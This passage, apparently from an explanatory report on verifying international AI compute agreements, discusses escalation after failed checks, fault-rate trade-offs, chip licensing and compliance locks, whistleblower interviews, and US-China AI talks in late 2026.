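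2. **Investigate the suspicious area.** The verifier takes more samples from the chips, buildings or staff concerned. The IAEA responds to some unclear findings by having a nuclear facility's entire inventory counted again. This is slow and expensive, which gives the prover a reason to keep careful records.
3. **Use more intrusive checks.** The audit room might release a longer explanation instead of a pass or fail, although a few kilobytes could reveal an algorithm. The prover's own engineers could examine the declarations and, if that settles nothing, the verifier's staff could read the code.
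4. **Pause the chips.** In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the prover turn off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. At $2 an hour per chip, a price that Baker and colleagues use for an H100, pausing 200,000 chips would cost $9.6 million a day.
5. **Impose part of a penalty.** This discourages a prover from committing many small violations, each too ambiguous to punish in full.

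If the prover refuses to cooperate, the verifier can presume a serious violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. The agreement could also define refusal as a violation. Once a violation is clear, the other parties could respond with sanctions, export controls or by breaching the agreement themselves. Baker and colleagues also mention cyber and military attacks. These responses would harm both sides, so they work best as deterrents.

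Cankaya wants the two sides to agree, before they deploy the system, on an escalation procedure that reliably determines whether a failed check was due to technical error or malice. He doesn't specify the steps, partly because they are a political question. Probably no procedure could always determine the cause, since a single mismatch that never recurs may leave no other evidence. So the two sides should also agree in advance on what to do when the cause remains unknown.

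### Too many alarms and too much tolerance

Suppose the audit room replays 3,000 requests a day and ordinary faults cause one check in 10,000 to fail. An honest prover would then fail about 110 checks a year. If each failure led to an accusation or a pause, the agreement would soon collapse. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

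But if the verifier routinely excuses 110 failures a year, a prover can hide cheating among them. Falsifying one request in 100,000 would add only about 11 failures a year, about as much as the total would vary by chance. In the earlier example of a 200,000-chip fleet, that rate would produce 170,000 false records a day.

The best remedy is fewer faults. Cankaya wants the system tested before deployment to identify typical false alarms and their causes. If the two sides could reduce the fault rate to one in a million, an honest prover would fail about once a year, and 11 extra failures would be obvious.

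Fewer faults would also protect the prover's secrets. A malicious verifier machine can leak data by disagreeing on purpose, because the verifier notices when an expected result is missing. The agreed limit on faults has to allow for accidental errors, so more reliable machines would let the prover insist on a stricter limit. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about three weeks at one fault a day, but about 16 months at one fault a month.

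### When the verifier can switch off the chips

With an *offline licence*, a chip slows itself down unless it regularly receives a signed permission. The verifier could sign a new licence only after seeing the chip's recent workload certificates. Chips in a hidden data centre would then soon become useless, because nobody could renew their licences without revealing the chips. A *compliance lock* goes further by making the hardware block any job that breaks the rules. Some versions would do this without outside approval.

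Both methods let the verifier enforce the rules as well as check compliance. A verifier who only receives reports has to persuade others to act on a failed check, but one who signs licences can respond by letting them expire. A rival could do the same in a trade dispute or a military crisis, shutting down hospitals' and banks' AI services along with any forbidden work. Even a false alarm could cause an outage. The prover might reasonably accept the same devices for monitoring but reject them as a condition for running its chips.

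Baker and colleagues mention requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The effect depends on what happens if the parties disagree. If chips keep running until four of five parties vote to stop them, a rival with two votes cannot shut them down alone. But if four of the five must sign each new licence, the same rival can stop the chips by withholding its two signatures. Letting any one party renew a licence would remove this danger, but a party friendly to the prover could then license a hidden data centre.

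Another of their proposals lets the verifier observe licensing but not block it. A small, known group of the prover's chips would approve all licence requests, and the verifier would monitor everything sent to and from that group. If the prover had declared 100,000 chips and the group issued licences for 104,000, the verifier would know that 4,000 were missing from the declaration, but it could not turn any of them off. An attacker could still disable all the chips by destroying the approval group, so the prover would keep spare approval chips in highly secure places, and the verifier could confirm that they were there.

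### Evidence from people

If each side claims that the other's machines report false data, more data from the same machines may not settle the dispute. People who worked on the project can provide independent evidence. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. These counts leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres.

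A state can watch its citizens' phones and computers, so Baker and colleagues propose that the prover regularly send relevant employees to a building that the verifier controls. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. Each employee would read the prover's declarations about their own work on a screen that neither side's representatives could see, and tell the verifier whether they were true. The verifier would take only a hash from the computer, to confirm that the employee had seen the same declarations the prover had submitted elsewhere.

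Rewards and asylum could encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reported awarding $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. Large rewards also invite false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the claim. To protect the prover's secrets, the two sides would agree on what the verifier may ask, and employees could tell their employer if the verifier asked for more.

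Interviews can also expose people who intend to keep a secret, because the members of a group have to keep their lies consistent with each other. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the prover's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. States would be unlikely to give an international agency its own spying powers, since that would expose them to new risks. But outsiders find it hard to check an intelligence agency's claims, as the Iraq case shows, so such claims may justify a closer inspection more easily than a penalty.

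A state can reduce all these risks by using a small, loyal and closely watched team, and such teams will become easier to form as AI does more of the engineering. But defeating the technical checks also takes people. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several layers of approval. An academic estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, so a verifier might be able to offer most of the leading ones a chance to talk.

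### US-China talks in late 2026

By early December 2026, the United States and China had announced no agreement under which either would verify the other's AI compute. The closest existing practice is American export control, in which the United States checks foreign buyers without being checked itself.

Several groups had called for more. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the US and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and track chips to verify the limits. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories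 included senior executives. IFP, an American think tank, then recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

That dialogue came out of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's summit in Washington in September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that they agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Trump ruled out a slowdown, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

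The incident channel was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA (2026), and the two sides relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A working channel could help with the first step of escalation, a request for clarification, but it would not provide inspectors, records or a right to challenge anything.

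After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The promise would also be hard to verify with the devices described so far, because a record of a model's answer does not show whether an officer considered it before giving an order.

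Engineers are already testing possible tools, before there is a treaty. Amodo Design reports that Lucid Computing has fitted racks of H100 servers with verification equipment, and that a government-funded team is trying to defeat that equipment. The team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures.
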